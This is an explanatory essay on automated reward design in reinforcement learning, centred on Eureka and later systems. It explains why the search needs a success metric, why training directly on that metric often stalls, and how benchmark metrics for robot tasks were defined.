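# Success metrics in automated reward design: why reward search needs them, where they come from, and what they leave unspecified

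## What does automated reward design need from its user?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which for robots is usually a simulation. At each step it observes the state of the environment (such as the angles of a robot's joints or the position of an object), chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to maximize the total reward over a whole attempt, or episode. What the user wants can affect training only through the reward function, the code that computes the reward at each step.

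The obvious reward for a robot arm learning to open a drawer is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a sparse reward, and it is hard to learn from. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never grips the handle and pulls, so nearly every attempt scores zero and the rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which adds terms that grow before the arm has succeeded, such as terms for bringing the gripper near the handle, closing the fingers around it, and each centimetre the drawer moves. Somebody has to choose these terms and their weights. If the weight on being near the handle is too large, the arm may learn to hover beside it and leave the drawer shut.

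*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. In automated reward design, a large language model instead writes candidate reward functions from a description of the task and the simulator's code. The search trains a policy with each candidate and continues from whichever candidate worked best. To compare candidates, it needs a success metric, a measure of how well a trained policy does the task. In Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built and that much later work is modeled on, the user supplies this metric as an input.

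### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues take their formal statement from a 2010 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, who had separated the reward from the measure of fitness as early as 2009. A reward design problem has four parts:

- M, the world model: the possible states, the possible actions, and the transition function, which determines how an action changes the state.
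- The space of reward functions in which the search takes place.
- A, the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy trained to maximise it. (The printed tuple has π_M in this place, but the text after it defines A_M.)
- F, the success metric, which takes a finished policy and returns one number. Ma and colleagues call it the fitness function.

The goal is to find the R that maximizes F(A(R)). In Eureka's version, all four parts are code, a sentence or short paragraph describes the task, and the output is the code for R.

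The formula contains one optimisation inside another. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, a recent successor to Eureka, write the two levels out separately. With F in place of their symbol for the metric, they are:

π_R = the policy π that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

R* = the reward function R that maximises F(π_R)

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training solves the upper line for one fixed R. The reward search works on the lower line, and each value of F it uses requires a full training run.

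R and F therefore serve different purposes, even when both are a few lines of code. R scores single steps and has to be something an agent can learn from, while F scores a finished policy and only has to rank policies correctly. The definition also allows the search to use F only by submitting a policy and reading its score. In practice, the language model that writes the rewards is given values of F but not its formula.

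F(A(R)) scores a reward together with a learning algorithm. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can perform very differently under other training settings. Their experiments used the settings that came with the benchmarks, which the benchmark designers had tuned to suit the human-written rewards. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether a candidate reward describes the task badly, or describes it well but this algorithm fails to learn from it with these settings.

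### Eureka step by step

One iteration of Ma and colleagues' search runs as follows.

1. The language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) receives the task description, e.g. "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". It also receives the part of the simulator's code that defines what the agent can observe, along with general advice on writing rewards. A script cuts the code down and leaves out any existing reward.
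2. The model writes 16 candidates independently of one another. Some of them crash. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, trains one policy on each candidate that runs.
4. F scores the policies, and the candidate with the highest score wins the iteration.
5. A script writes a short training report on the winner, which Ma and colleagues call the reward reflection. It lists the value of every term in the reward, and the value of F, at regular intervals during training.
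6. The winner and its report go back to the language model with a request for something better, and the next 16 candidates follow.

Each run has five iterations and covers 80 candidates. Ma and colleagues made five independent runs per environment, or 400 candidates, which comes to 11,600 across their 29 simulated robot tasks. Nearly all of these would have needed their own policy training. This is feasible because the simulator, Isaac Gym, trains policies on graphics processors at up to a thousand times the usual speed. A run took less than a day on one machine with eight such processors.

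F has to be code because of how many results it must score. A person could watch one humanoid and give an opinion on its gait, but watching 400 for every task and ranking them consistently is the sort of labour that automation is meant to remove.

### Four uses of one metric

The ranking in step 4 is the most visible use of F. One line of the pseudo-code assigns each candidate the score F(R), which is shorthand for training a policy on R and scoring the policy. All of the search's selection pressure comes from this line. Each intermediate candidate gets only one training run, so selection depends partly on luck, and a mediocre reward with a lucky run can beat a better one.

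F also goes into the text that the language model reads. In one example from Ma and colleagues, a simulated hand has to turn an object to a series of target orientations. The first winning reward had a single term, for closeness to the target orientation. In its training report, that term barely changed, from 0.31 early in training to 0.32 at the end, while F (here the number of successes in a row) rose from 0.83 to 8.83. Someone who saw only the reward would have concluded that training had stalled. Given both series, the language model rated the term mostly adequate, kept it and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The best score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The standing instructions also use F, requiring the model to rewrite the whole reward if success rates stay near zero.

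The model can learn from the score that a reward works, but not why. When Ma and colleagues cut the reports down to the values of F, the average score on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. So information about the individual reward terms helps the model rewrite the reward, although only F was used for selection in both versions.

The third use is to choose the final reward. Eureka keeps the candidate with the highest F across the iterations of a run, and the main results come from the best of the five runs, again by F.

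Finally, Ma and colleagues use F to report their results. They train five new policies on the final reward and average their F scores. On the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, they report this average as a success rate. On the Isaac Gym tasks, they rescale it against the F of policies trained on human-written rewards. The main finding, that Eureka beats expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, is based on F scores, so it depends on how well F measures success on each task.

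### How visible the requirement is

Someone who reads only the abstract will probably miss this. In it, Ma and colleagues stress that Eureka works "without any task-specific prompting or pre-defined reward templates", and NVIDIA, where several of them worked, made the same point when it announced the system. The claim is true in the sense they intend, as a comparison with an earlier system, L2R, which requires a person to write a template describing the robot's possible motions and a small library of reward functions. Eureka needs neither, and only the task description and the environment code in its prompts change from task to task.

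The "Require" line at the top of the pseudo-code lists five inputs: the task description, the environment code, the language model, the fitness function F and the initial prompt. The model and the prompt are the same for every task, training needs the environment code anyway, and the description takes a minute to write. F is the only input that somebody has to program for each new task just so that the search can run. The experiments avoided this work because both benchmarks came with a metric for every task, but a user with a new task has to write one.

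Ma and colleagues disclose this requirement. They define F in their second section, before they describe the method, and print the metric for each of the 29 tasks in an appendix. They also concede that F "may not fully align with human intent" and may not exist for many open-ended tasks. The requirement is "hidden" in the sense that it is easy to miss, because the abstract and the publicity emphasize other things and the benchmarks already supplied a metric.

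Later systems still need a success metric. isaac-sim's *Isaac Lab Eureka*, a public implementation of Eureka for a newer simulation framework, picks the best policy by a "success_metric" that the task's configuration must contain. Under the heading "Limitations", its documentation advises users to define an accurate one. Chang and colleagues split the writing of candidate rewards among three differently instructed roles of the language model, and they keep the five best rewards found so far in a pool from which later candidates borrow. Their search still trains 16 candidates per iteration and ranks them by a task metric. The same metric controls entry to the pool, since a new reward is added only if its score beats the lowest one there. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, say that Eureka-like methods typically rely on coarse signals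 such as success rates.

### What breaks without it

A user who has a task description and a simulator but no F can still run part of Eureka. The language model can write 16 rewards, the computer can discard those that crash, and training can produce a policy from each of the rest. The search then stops because there is no way to tell which policy is best.

The tempting substitute is the reward itself. Every policy finishes training with a total reward, so why not keep the candidate whose policy earned the most? The trouble is that each candidate defines its own scale, as a toy case shows. A cart stands at one end of a track one metre long and should stop at a mark at the other end. It can move up to 5 centimetres per step, it can stop or reverse at once, and an episode lasts 120 steps. F is 1 if the cart is at the mark when the episode ends and 0 if it is not. A language model proposes two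 rewards:

- R₁ gives 1 − d at each step, where d is the distance to the mark in metres.
- R₂ gives 10 for each step at full speed, and proportionally less for slower movement. (Somebody reasoned that a cart has to move to get anywhere.)

Training succeeds on both. The policy trained on R₁ drives to the mark in 20 steps and stays there. The policy trained on R₂ shuttles back and forth at full speed until time runs out, which finds it back at the start. Adding up the rewards, without discounting, gives these totals:

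| | Total under R₁ | Total under R₂ | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on R₁ | 110.5 | 200 | 1 |
| Policy trained on R₂ | 60 | 1,200 | 0 |

If we score each policy by its total under its own reward, the useless one wins by 1,200 to 110.5. This comparison can't measure success, because the result depends on how each reward is scaled. Multiplying R₁ by 100 multiplies every policy's total under R₁ by 100, so the best policy for R₁ stays the same, but the other candidate now wins by 11,050 to 1,200.

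Putting the rewards on a common scale does not solve the problem. If we divide each total by the highest total possible under that reward, both policies score exactly 1, because each is already the best possible policy for the reward it was trained on. The rescaled score measures how fully training maximised a reward, not whether that reward was worth maximising. We could instead score both policies with the same reward, by reading down a column of the table, but the first policy wins under R₁ and the second wins under R₂. Somebody still has to pick the column, and in doing so they choose a success metric.

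Eureka's own output also shows the problem of scale. Ma and colleagues print two successive rewards for the running humanoid, both with a term that grows exponentially with forward velocity v. In the first, the term is exp(v), and it reached 235 during training, while a second term, for upright posture, never exceeded 3.4. After the report showed this imbalance, the language model changed the velocity term to exp(v/5). At a velocity of 5, the old term gives 148 and the new one 2.7. The humanoid would have to run at about 27 to collect 235 from the new term. The second reward was better by F, with 4.37 against 3.79, but a ranking by the rewards' own totals would almost certainly have rejected it. Eureka's prompt suggests normalising the rewards and offers an exponential as an example, which the model used, but such general advice does not put 16 independently written programs on a common scale.

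When F is missing, Ma and colleagues propose that a person give the feedback instead. In their test, a person watched the humanoid after each round of training and described in ordinary language what was wrong, first that it moved in forward squat jumps, then that it walked like a duck, then that it hopped on one foot. The language model revised the reward each time. Afterwards, 20 people who had no part in the research compared videos of the result with videos of the best humanoid from the metric-driven search. A large majority preferred the one trained with human feedback, although it ran somewhat slower. That is decent evidence that the metric had missed something people care about, though it comes from one task and a small panel of students. The language model also wrote only one candidate per iteration instead of the usual 16, which Ma and colleagues mention only in an appendix. The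 person therefore replaced F as the source of feedback, but with only one candidate to consider, the method no longer included the large-scale comparison of candidates that is F's main use.

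## If success can be measured, why not train on that measure?

A user who has written F, the code that recognises success, could give it to the learning algorithm as the reward and skip the search. This would take one training run instead of 80, and the agent would practise exactly what the user later measures. Training on F sometimes works, but it fails when an untrained agent almost never succeeds, and it can fail even when F gives an informative number at every step.

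### Why a success-only reward stalls

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices in a row, each between two options, and F is 1 if all 20 are right and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in 1,048,576 episodes. After a million episodes, there is still a 39% chance that it has never succeeded. Each extra choice doubles the average wait, so with 30 choices the wait is about a billion episodes.

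Until the first success, the agent learns nothing. PPO, the algorithm that Eureka uses, is a policy-gradient method. Such methods run a batch of N episodes and estimate from them how to change the policy's parameters. In the simplest version, the estimate is:

(1/N) Σᵢ (Gᵢ − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Gᵢ is the total reward of episode i, b is the average total in the batch, and the inner sum runs over the steps of that episode. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in parameters that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The update therefore makes actions from episodes with above-average totals more likely and actions from those with below-average totals less likely. If every episode scores 0, then Gᵢ − b is 0 for every episode, and the whole estimate is 0. The policy stays random, so the next batch will probably score 0 as well.

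A reward could instead give 1/20 for each right choice. A random agent gets 10 choices right on average, give or take about two, so almost every batch contains better and worse episodes, and the first update improves the policy. The best policy is unchanged, because only 20 right choices give the maximum reward. But writing this reward requires knowing which choices are right along the way. For a robot arm nobody knows this exactly, and the terms of a shaped reward are guesses about it.

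### A search over 3,240 rewards

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested how much the choice of reward matters in a world small enough for a brute-force search. Their agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with some walls, with food in one corner and water in another. These corners differ between lifetimes but stay fixed within each. The agent can move, eat and drink. Eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step, and a thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking itself adds no fitness.

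The candidate rewards could depend only on hunger and thirst, so each consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them. For each, they simulated agents over lifetimes of 75,000 steps and averaged the fitness. The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of every action in every state. The best reward was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
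|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. That row's two values differ by 0.04, which is the penalty for being thirsty, and fitness peaked at this penalty. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent kept drinking and ate too rarely.

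The most literal way to train on F is to give a positive reward when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise. Agents trained this way did very badly, and Singh and colleagues suspect the lack of negative rewards is the reason. Their agents start with value estimates close to zero for all actions. A small penalty pushes the estimate for an action the agent has tried below the others, so the agent tries something else next. A reward of zero doesn't lower the estimate in this way, so it doesn't prompt the agent to try other actions.

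Given unlimited time, Q-learning would find the best policy for any of these rewards, including the fitness-based ones, so the penalty for thirst is not needed to define the task. It helps the agent eat more in a limited lifetime, part of which is spent learning.

In a second experiment, two boxes hold food, which the agent can eat only in the step after it opens a box. In one condition, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime, so nothing the agent does can raise its fitness in that period. The best of some 54,000 rewards gave a slightly smaller penalty for a half-open box (−0.01) than for the usual hungry state (−0.05). Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, and they ate at a nearly constant rate from the moment food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes at step 10,000.

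### The designer's goal and the agent's goal

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) generalized these findings. It argues that because an agent is limited, it should often be given a goal different from the designer's own, and that the best goal depends on the agent's limits. The paper calls the designer's goal the objective reward, which corresponds to F, and the agent's goal the internal reward, which corresponds to R.

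The claim is based on a comparison of six kinds of agent. They differ in their reward (either the designer's goal or whichever reward best serves it) and in other settings, such as how far ahead they plan.

| | Settings the designer happens to use | Best settings within the computing limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is the designer's goal | conventional agent | best limited agent | best unlimited agent |
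| Reward is the one that serves the goal best | conventional agent with a better reward | best limited agent with a better reward | best possible agent |

Moving right or down the table can never lower the designer's score, since it only adds options. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that moving down the middle column raises the score in many environments. They also conjecture that moving down the right-hand column gains nothing, because an unlimited agent can maximise the designer's goal directly and doesn't need a different one. (The paper's sentence refers to the two rightmost agents of the bottom row, but its reasoning applies to the right-hand column.) If that is correct, a separate reward compensates for weak learners and becomes less necessary as learners improve.

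Their first experiment varies the limit directly. A simulated bird lives in a 3-by-3 maze of dead-end corridors, with one worm at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see the worm, learns a model of the maze and plans d steps ahead. If the worm is more than d steps away, every plan scores zero and the bird moves at random.

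The internal reward adds a second term, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. This term rewards the bird for doing what it has not done lately, so it explores systematically. Sorg and colleagues tuned the weights of the two terms separately for each planning depth. At depth 0 the bird does not plan, so no reward can help. At depth 8 it plans far enough ahead from anywhere in the maze that the designer's own goal works as well as any other reward. At depths in between, the internal reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as planning two steps further.

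In the second experiment the bird plans without a depth limit but cannot see the worm until it stands on the same square.

| Agent | Worms per step | Roughly one worm every |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 170 steps |
| Reward is the designer's goal | 0.0000086 | 116,000 steps |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 steps |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 9 steps |

The bird with the designer's goal does about 700 times worse than one that moves at random. Its limited view probably gives it a wrong model of the maze, and a bird that always follows its best plan can get stuck in a loop that random steps would break. The best internal reward puts almost seven times as much weight on novelty as on worms, yet the bird that uses it reaches about 65% of the score of the unbounded agent, which tracks the places it has checked since its last meal.

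An agent can also be limited by a faulty model rather than by poor exploration. In another maze, the bird's location sensor fails inside a dark room, so its model of the room is wrong. When rewarded only for worms, it repeatedly enters and leaves the room on the same side and earns 0.0138 per step. With an internal reward that penalises places where its predictions fail, it takes the longer route around the room and earns 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 earned by the best agent that avoids the room. Almost the same reward weights worked in a different maze, where the obstacle was a fan.

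Sorg and colleagues built these tiny mazes to expose particular limits, so the results show that a separate reward can help, but not how often it does. The fifth experiment uses a standard control problem designed by others, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. Adding a reward term for the tip's height sped up learning at every resolution tried except the coarsest. In every experiment, the search chose the internal reward by the designer's score, as Eureka chooses R by F.

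### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A separate reward brings a risk, because the policy that is best for R may not be best for F. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra terms are free of this risk. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. For the cart of the earlier example, which has to stop at a mark, Φ could be minus the distance to the mark. Then add to the original reward, for each move from state s to state s′, the term

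H(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted total of these terms is:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)]
= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]
= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum, so all the middle terms cancel. If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, not on what it did. Every policy's score therefore shifts by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this preserves the whole ranking of policies, not only the winner.

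*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a potential of zero in all terminal states. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) differs between policies, and an agent can gain by finishing in a high-potential state instead of doing the task.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such terms can give positive reward for single steps in a loop, but looping cannot raise the total. This corrects a claim people sometimes make, that the terms give nothing for going round in circles. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the cart has unlimited time and starts half a metre from the mark, so Φ = −0.5. If it never moves, it receives 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.005 at every step, for a discounted sum of 0.5. If it drives to the mark, where the episode ends, its discounted sum is also 0.5. The extra term rewards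 each move in the right direction early, but only the original reward determines which of the two policies scores higher.

A small change destroys this property. Suppose the cart receives 1 per metre for moving towards the mark and loses nothing for moving away. Over 120 steps, a cart that starts a metre away and drives straight there receives 1, while one that shuttles back and forth receives 3. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaped rewards to terms that are not differences of potentials. They also proved that any other form of added term may change the best policy unless one knows more about the environment.

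This also happens in real projects. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) describes how Sony's researchers trained an agent to race in the video game Gran Turismo by rewarding it for progress round the track. Against a fast opponent, the agent learned to follow the other car, which brought plenty of reward without the risk of a collision. The researchers noticed this in its behaviour and added a reward for overtaking.

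The theorem concerns the best possible policy, not the policy that a training run of fixed length will find, and learning speed still depends on the choice of Φ. Attempts to extend the theorem have had mixed results. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any reward into potential form and a 2022 paper that showed the conversion can change the best policy. The 2022 paper proposed shrinking the extra terms to zero by the end of training.

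Rewards written by language models rarely have the safe form, and Eureka's prompts contain no instruction to use it. Ma and colleagues print one reward for a simulated hand that turns an object to a target orientation. It adds 0.5 times a closeness-to-target term and 0.3 times a term based on the fingertips' distance from the object, and subtracts 0.2 times a term based on the object's spin. This rewards the hand for being in a good state at every step, not for the change from one state to the next. The reward also replaces F instead of adding to it, so there is no original reward whose best policy the theorem could preserve.

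In theory, an agent could earn a high reward of this kind without ever succeeding. When the hand reaches the target, the simulator sets a new random target and the closeness term drops. A hand that held the object just short of the required precision would instead collect nearly the full closeness reward for the rest of the episode. In the training run described earlier, where closeness was the only term, the agent did not do this, which was evident only from the rise in F.

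Comparing a new reward with a trusted one would not have shown how well the new one trains a policy either. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with human-written ones and found that most correlated only weakly with them, although Eureka's usually trained better policies as measured by F. A few of Eureka's rewards correlated negatively with the human-written ones and still did much better.

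### What happens when researchers train on F

Ma and colleagues tested the direct approach as a baseline called "Sparse", which uses F itself as the reward, with the same learning algorithm and settings as the other methods. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on seven of the same tasks and reported the scores in their paper on *RF-Agent*, a reward search that arranges its candidates in a tree. Higher scores are better, and zero is the best possible score on the two tasks with negative numbers.

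| Task | What F measures | Trained on F | Trained on human-written reward | Trained on Eureka's reward (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged runner) | forward speed | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 |
| Humanoid | forward speed | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 |
| Anymal (four-legged robot) | minus the error in following a set velocity | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Quadcopter | minus the distance from a set point | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
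| Allegro hand | successes in a row | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 |
| Shadow hand | successes in a row | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 |
| Franka arm, cabinet | whether the cabinet is open | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 |

Training on F came last in every row. Chang and colleagues tested six of these tasks, and a similar baseline came last on all of them. Their baseline gives reward only on success, so the figures differ (for the ant, for example, it scored 1.00, against 6.33 with the human-written reward).

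The exploration argument accounts for the last three rows. An untrained hand rarely turns an object to within the tolerance, and an untrained arm rarely opens a cabinet. But the label "Sparse" is wrong for the first four rows. Speed, velocity error and distance change at every step, so even an agent's first episode gives it a signal of how far it moved forward. The ant trained on speed alone still reached only about 2% of the speed it reached with the human-written reward.

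Gao and colleagues give the general reason that F is often one-dimensional as well as sparse. A measure of speed includes no separate reward for staying upright or keeping the legs coordinated, and a runner needs to do both before it can be fast.

For the two tasks with negative scores, another cause is possible. When every step lowers the score and a crash ends the episode, as it does in many simulators, a poor policy can raise its total by crashing early. A drone that averages a metre from its target loses 500 over 500 steps, but only 10 if it hits the ground after 10 steps. The human-written rewards seem to avoid this. Ma and colleagues imitated them when writing reward terms for L2R, the earlier system, and for these two tasks those terms turn the error into a positive number, such as 1/(1 + d²) for the drone's distance d. Neither group tested this explanation. If it is right, F ranks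 finished policies correctly on these tasks, and adding only a constant bonus for each step in the air would make it a much better reward.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to F. The benchmarks' training settings suit the human-written rewards, and a reward on a very different scale may need different settings. Eureka also uses more compute, since its final reward is the best of hundreds, while the baseline gets no search. Lee and colleagues ran a better test on two other sets of robot tasks, giving the success-only baseline the same computing budget as their own reward-writing system. They still regard this baseline as a lower bound on performance.

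The gap is also less convincing on some tasks than on others. The humanoid's runs on F varied widely, with a mean of 3.01 and a standard deviation of 1.99. Gao and colleagues also ran Eureka with a smaller language model, GPT-4o-mini. Compared with training on F alone, its reward was hardly better for the humanoid, which scored 3.29, and worse for the cabinet task, where the score fell to 0.01. A search that uses a weak language model to write rewards can take 80 training runs and do no better than training on F directly.

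The baseline also affects how large the reported gains look. Researchers convert scores to a common scale on which training on F counts as 0 and training on the human-written reward counts as 1. On the cabinet task these two scores are only 0.07 apart, so the 0.79 reached by Gao and colleagues' method becomes almost 11 on this scale. Their average over the seven tasks is 2.68, but it would be about 1.34 without the cabinet task.

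### When training on F is enough

Training directly on F works if F is informative from the start and nothing else has to be learned first. The classic example is balancing a pole on a cart, where Ma and colleagues define F as how long the pole stays up. Mathewson notes that the standard reward for this task amounts to the same thing. A random policy keeps the pole up briefly, and slightly different policies keep it up slightly longer, so performance can improve gradually throughout training.

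A success-only reward can also work if success is common. Mathewson's example is the Go program of Silver and colleagues, whose reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. Combined with deep learning and tree search, this reward was enough to master the game. Games have an advantage because an agent that plays against copies of itself wins about half the time at every stage of training, so wins and losses are always informative. Even so, a success-only reward can slow training. OpenAI's team tried one for the video game Dota 2 and reported that the agent "trained an order of magnitude slower" than with their shaped reward and stalled for a while midway.

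Faster simulation only partly solves the problem. In the example with 20 choices, a simulator that runs a thousand times as many episodes makes up for about ten more choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Using the compute from an 80-candidate search to train with F instead makes up for about six. Massively parallel simulation can therefore make a moderately rare success learnable, but each further choice that the agent has to get right by chance doubles the number of episodes needed. The results in the table already come from Isaac Gym, the simulator that gives Eureka its speed, and the hands still learned almost nothing from F.

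Hindsight relabelling lets an agent learn from failed attempts. Suppose a hand should turn a block to face north but leaves it facing east. The algorithm stores a second copy of the episode with east as the target and a reward for success. The policy takes the target as an input, so it learns from this copy how to reach east. After enough relabelled episodes, it can reach most directions, including north. The method requires that F can score any outcome against any target and that random behaviour produces a useful variety of outcomes. It suits turning and placing objects. It does little for a cabinet that stays shut in every attempt, since the agent learns only how to leave it shut. It also doesn't apply to a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, because that task has no target to replace. The learning algorithm must be able to reuse old, altered episodes, which standard PPO cannot.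 Neither Ma and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues compare their methods with hindsight relabelling, so their results don't show how many of the hand tasks it would solve without a shaped reward.

Starting with a policy that already has some skill makes the biggest difference. If the agent in the example gets each choice right 90% of the time instead of 50%, it succeeds in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its episodes. A batch of a hundred episodes then contains about a dozen successes, which is enough to learn from a reward for success alone. Developers of language models rely on this when they train on mathematics problems and reward only the right final answer. The pretrained model already solves some of the problems, so training has successes to reinforce.

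In robotics, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, apply the same idea inside a reward search. Eureka trains every candidate's policy from scratch, whereas their system starts each one from the best policy of the previous round, which largely removes the phase in which the robot cannot perform basic movements. Because a fully trained policy can be slow to learn anything new, the system mixes in some random parameters, using short trial runs to set the proportion. Huang and colleagues report an average normalised improvement of 95.3% with 89% of the data. They still use shaped rewards from a language model and choose among them by F, so the result doesn't show that a robot with a head start could learn from F alone.

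Prior training on a related task can be necessary even with a shaped reward. Ma and colleagues wanted a simulated hand to spin a pen through a fixed sequence of orientations. A policy trained on this from scratch, with a reward from Eureka, could not complete one cycle. Neither could a policy that had only learned to turn the pen to random orientations. When they trained that second policy further on the spinning sequence, with the same reward, it spun the pen for many cycles in a row.

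## Where do success metrics come from?

People who build reward-search systems rarely write the success metrics. They test on benchmarks, which are published collections of simulated tasks that come with code to score a policy. Ma and colleagues took nine of Eureka's 29 metrics from Isaac Gym and the other 20 from Bidexterous Manipulation, a set of two-handed tasks that Yuanpei Chen and colleagues published in 2022. The human-written rewards that Eureka's rewards are compared with come from the same benchmarks, so the researchers who designed a task supplied both its reward and its definition of success.

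### Five forms of metric

The 29 metrics take five forms.

| Form | Tasks | Example | Value of F in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time survived | 2 | Pole on a cart | how long the episode lasts |
| Negative error | 2 | Quadcopter | minus the distance from a set point |
| Progress per step | 2 | Ant, humanoid | distance covered since the previous step |
| Successes in a row | 2 | Shadow hand | number of target orientations reached one after another |
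| Threshold test | 21 | Franka arm, cabinet | 1 if the cabinet's position is above 0.39, otherwise 0 |

Some of these metrics are short only because the environment's code contains the rest of the definition. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, F is "duration", which doesn't mention the pole. The environment's code ends the episode when the pole tips past a certain angle, so whoever chose that angle decided what counts as upright.

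Other metrics contain a judgement that is easy to overlook. Anymal, the four-legged robot, has to follow a set velocity, and its F is minus the sum of its errors in linear and angular velocity. Adding the errors without weights is a choice, perhaps a reasonable one, to count an error of one metre per second as much as an error of one radian per second.

All 20 two-handed tasks use threshold tests. Most of the tests compare one distance or angle with a cut-off. The distance cut-offs range from 0.03 for catching a thrown object to 0.5 for a door handle. Ma and colleagues describe the two-handed metrics as all binary, but the one for pushing two blocks gives half a point when only the left block reaches its target.

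A few of the tests contain a scaling factor that a yes-or-no test doesn't need. The test for pulling the cap off a pen is 5 × distance > 1.5, which is the same as distance > 0.3. One condition for stacking blocks is 50 × (0.05 − z) > 1, which is the same as z < 0.03. In a reward, such a factor would set the weight of a term, so these tests were probably copied from the benchmark's reward code.

### What the author of one metric had to know

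Ma and colleagues had to make several decisions to write the one-line metric for the five-fingered Shadow hand in their appendix. The metric, F, is the number of consecutive successes, where a success means rot_dist < 0.1.

The author first needed a variable that marks success. The simulator stores an orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and subtracting one quaternion from another does not give an angle. A standard formula does, and Ma and colleagues use it in the reward terms they wrote for the earlier system L2R:

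rot_dist = 2 arcsin(min(‖v(q₁q̄₂)‖, 1))

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two orientations, q̄₂ is the inverse of q₂, and q₁q̄₂ is the rotation between them. The function v takes the vector part of q₁q̄₂, which is three of its four numbers. For a rotation by an angle θ, the vector part has length sin(θ/2), so the formula returns θ.

The threshold of 0.1 radians is about 5.7 degrees, but other researchers have used a different value for much the same task. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) reproduced an earlier OpenAI experiment with a tolerance of 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. The share of all possible orientations within an angle θ of a target is (θ − sin θ)/π, so a randomly oriented object is within 0.4 radians about once in 300 tries and within 0.1 radians about once in 19,000. Makoviychuk and colleagues reached 20 successes in a row with a simple network and 40 with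 one that has a memory, but these counts can't be compared with counts at the stricter tolerance.

The author also had to decide when to measure. In this benchmark, a target counts as reached as soon as the object is within the tolerance, even if it is still spinning, and the simulator then sets a new target. "Spin the object to a target orientation" could just as naturally mean that the hand must also hold the object still for a second, which would be a harder task.

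A count of consecutive successes also needs a rule for when the series ends. MotrixLab's *Shadow Hand Cube Repose*, a version of the task for another simulator, counts the cube as dropped and ends the episode when the cube is 0.24 metres from where it should be. In Rofunc, a robot-learning library with its own variant of the task, the reward function takes the success counts as inputs. Its other inputs include the tolerance, the drop distance, a maximum number of consecutive successes, an averaging factor, and a switch for ignoring rotation about one axis. The switch is useful for an object like a pen, which looks the same however far it rolls about its length.

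Finally, someone has to combine many results into one number. The simulator runs many copies of the hand at once, and Eureka gives the language model the mean of F over the copies. A mean of 8 could come from a policy that succeeds 8 times in every copy, or from one that succeeds 16 times in half of them and drops the object immediately in the rest. For the final results, Ma and colleagues record F at ten points during each of five training runs and average the highest value from each run, so a policy that gets worse after its peak is still scored at its peak.

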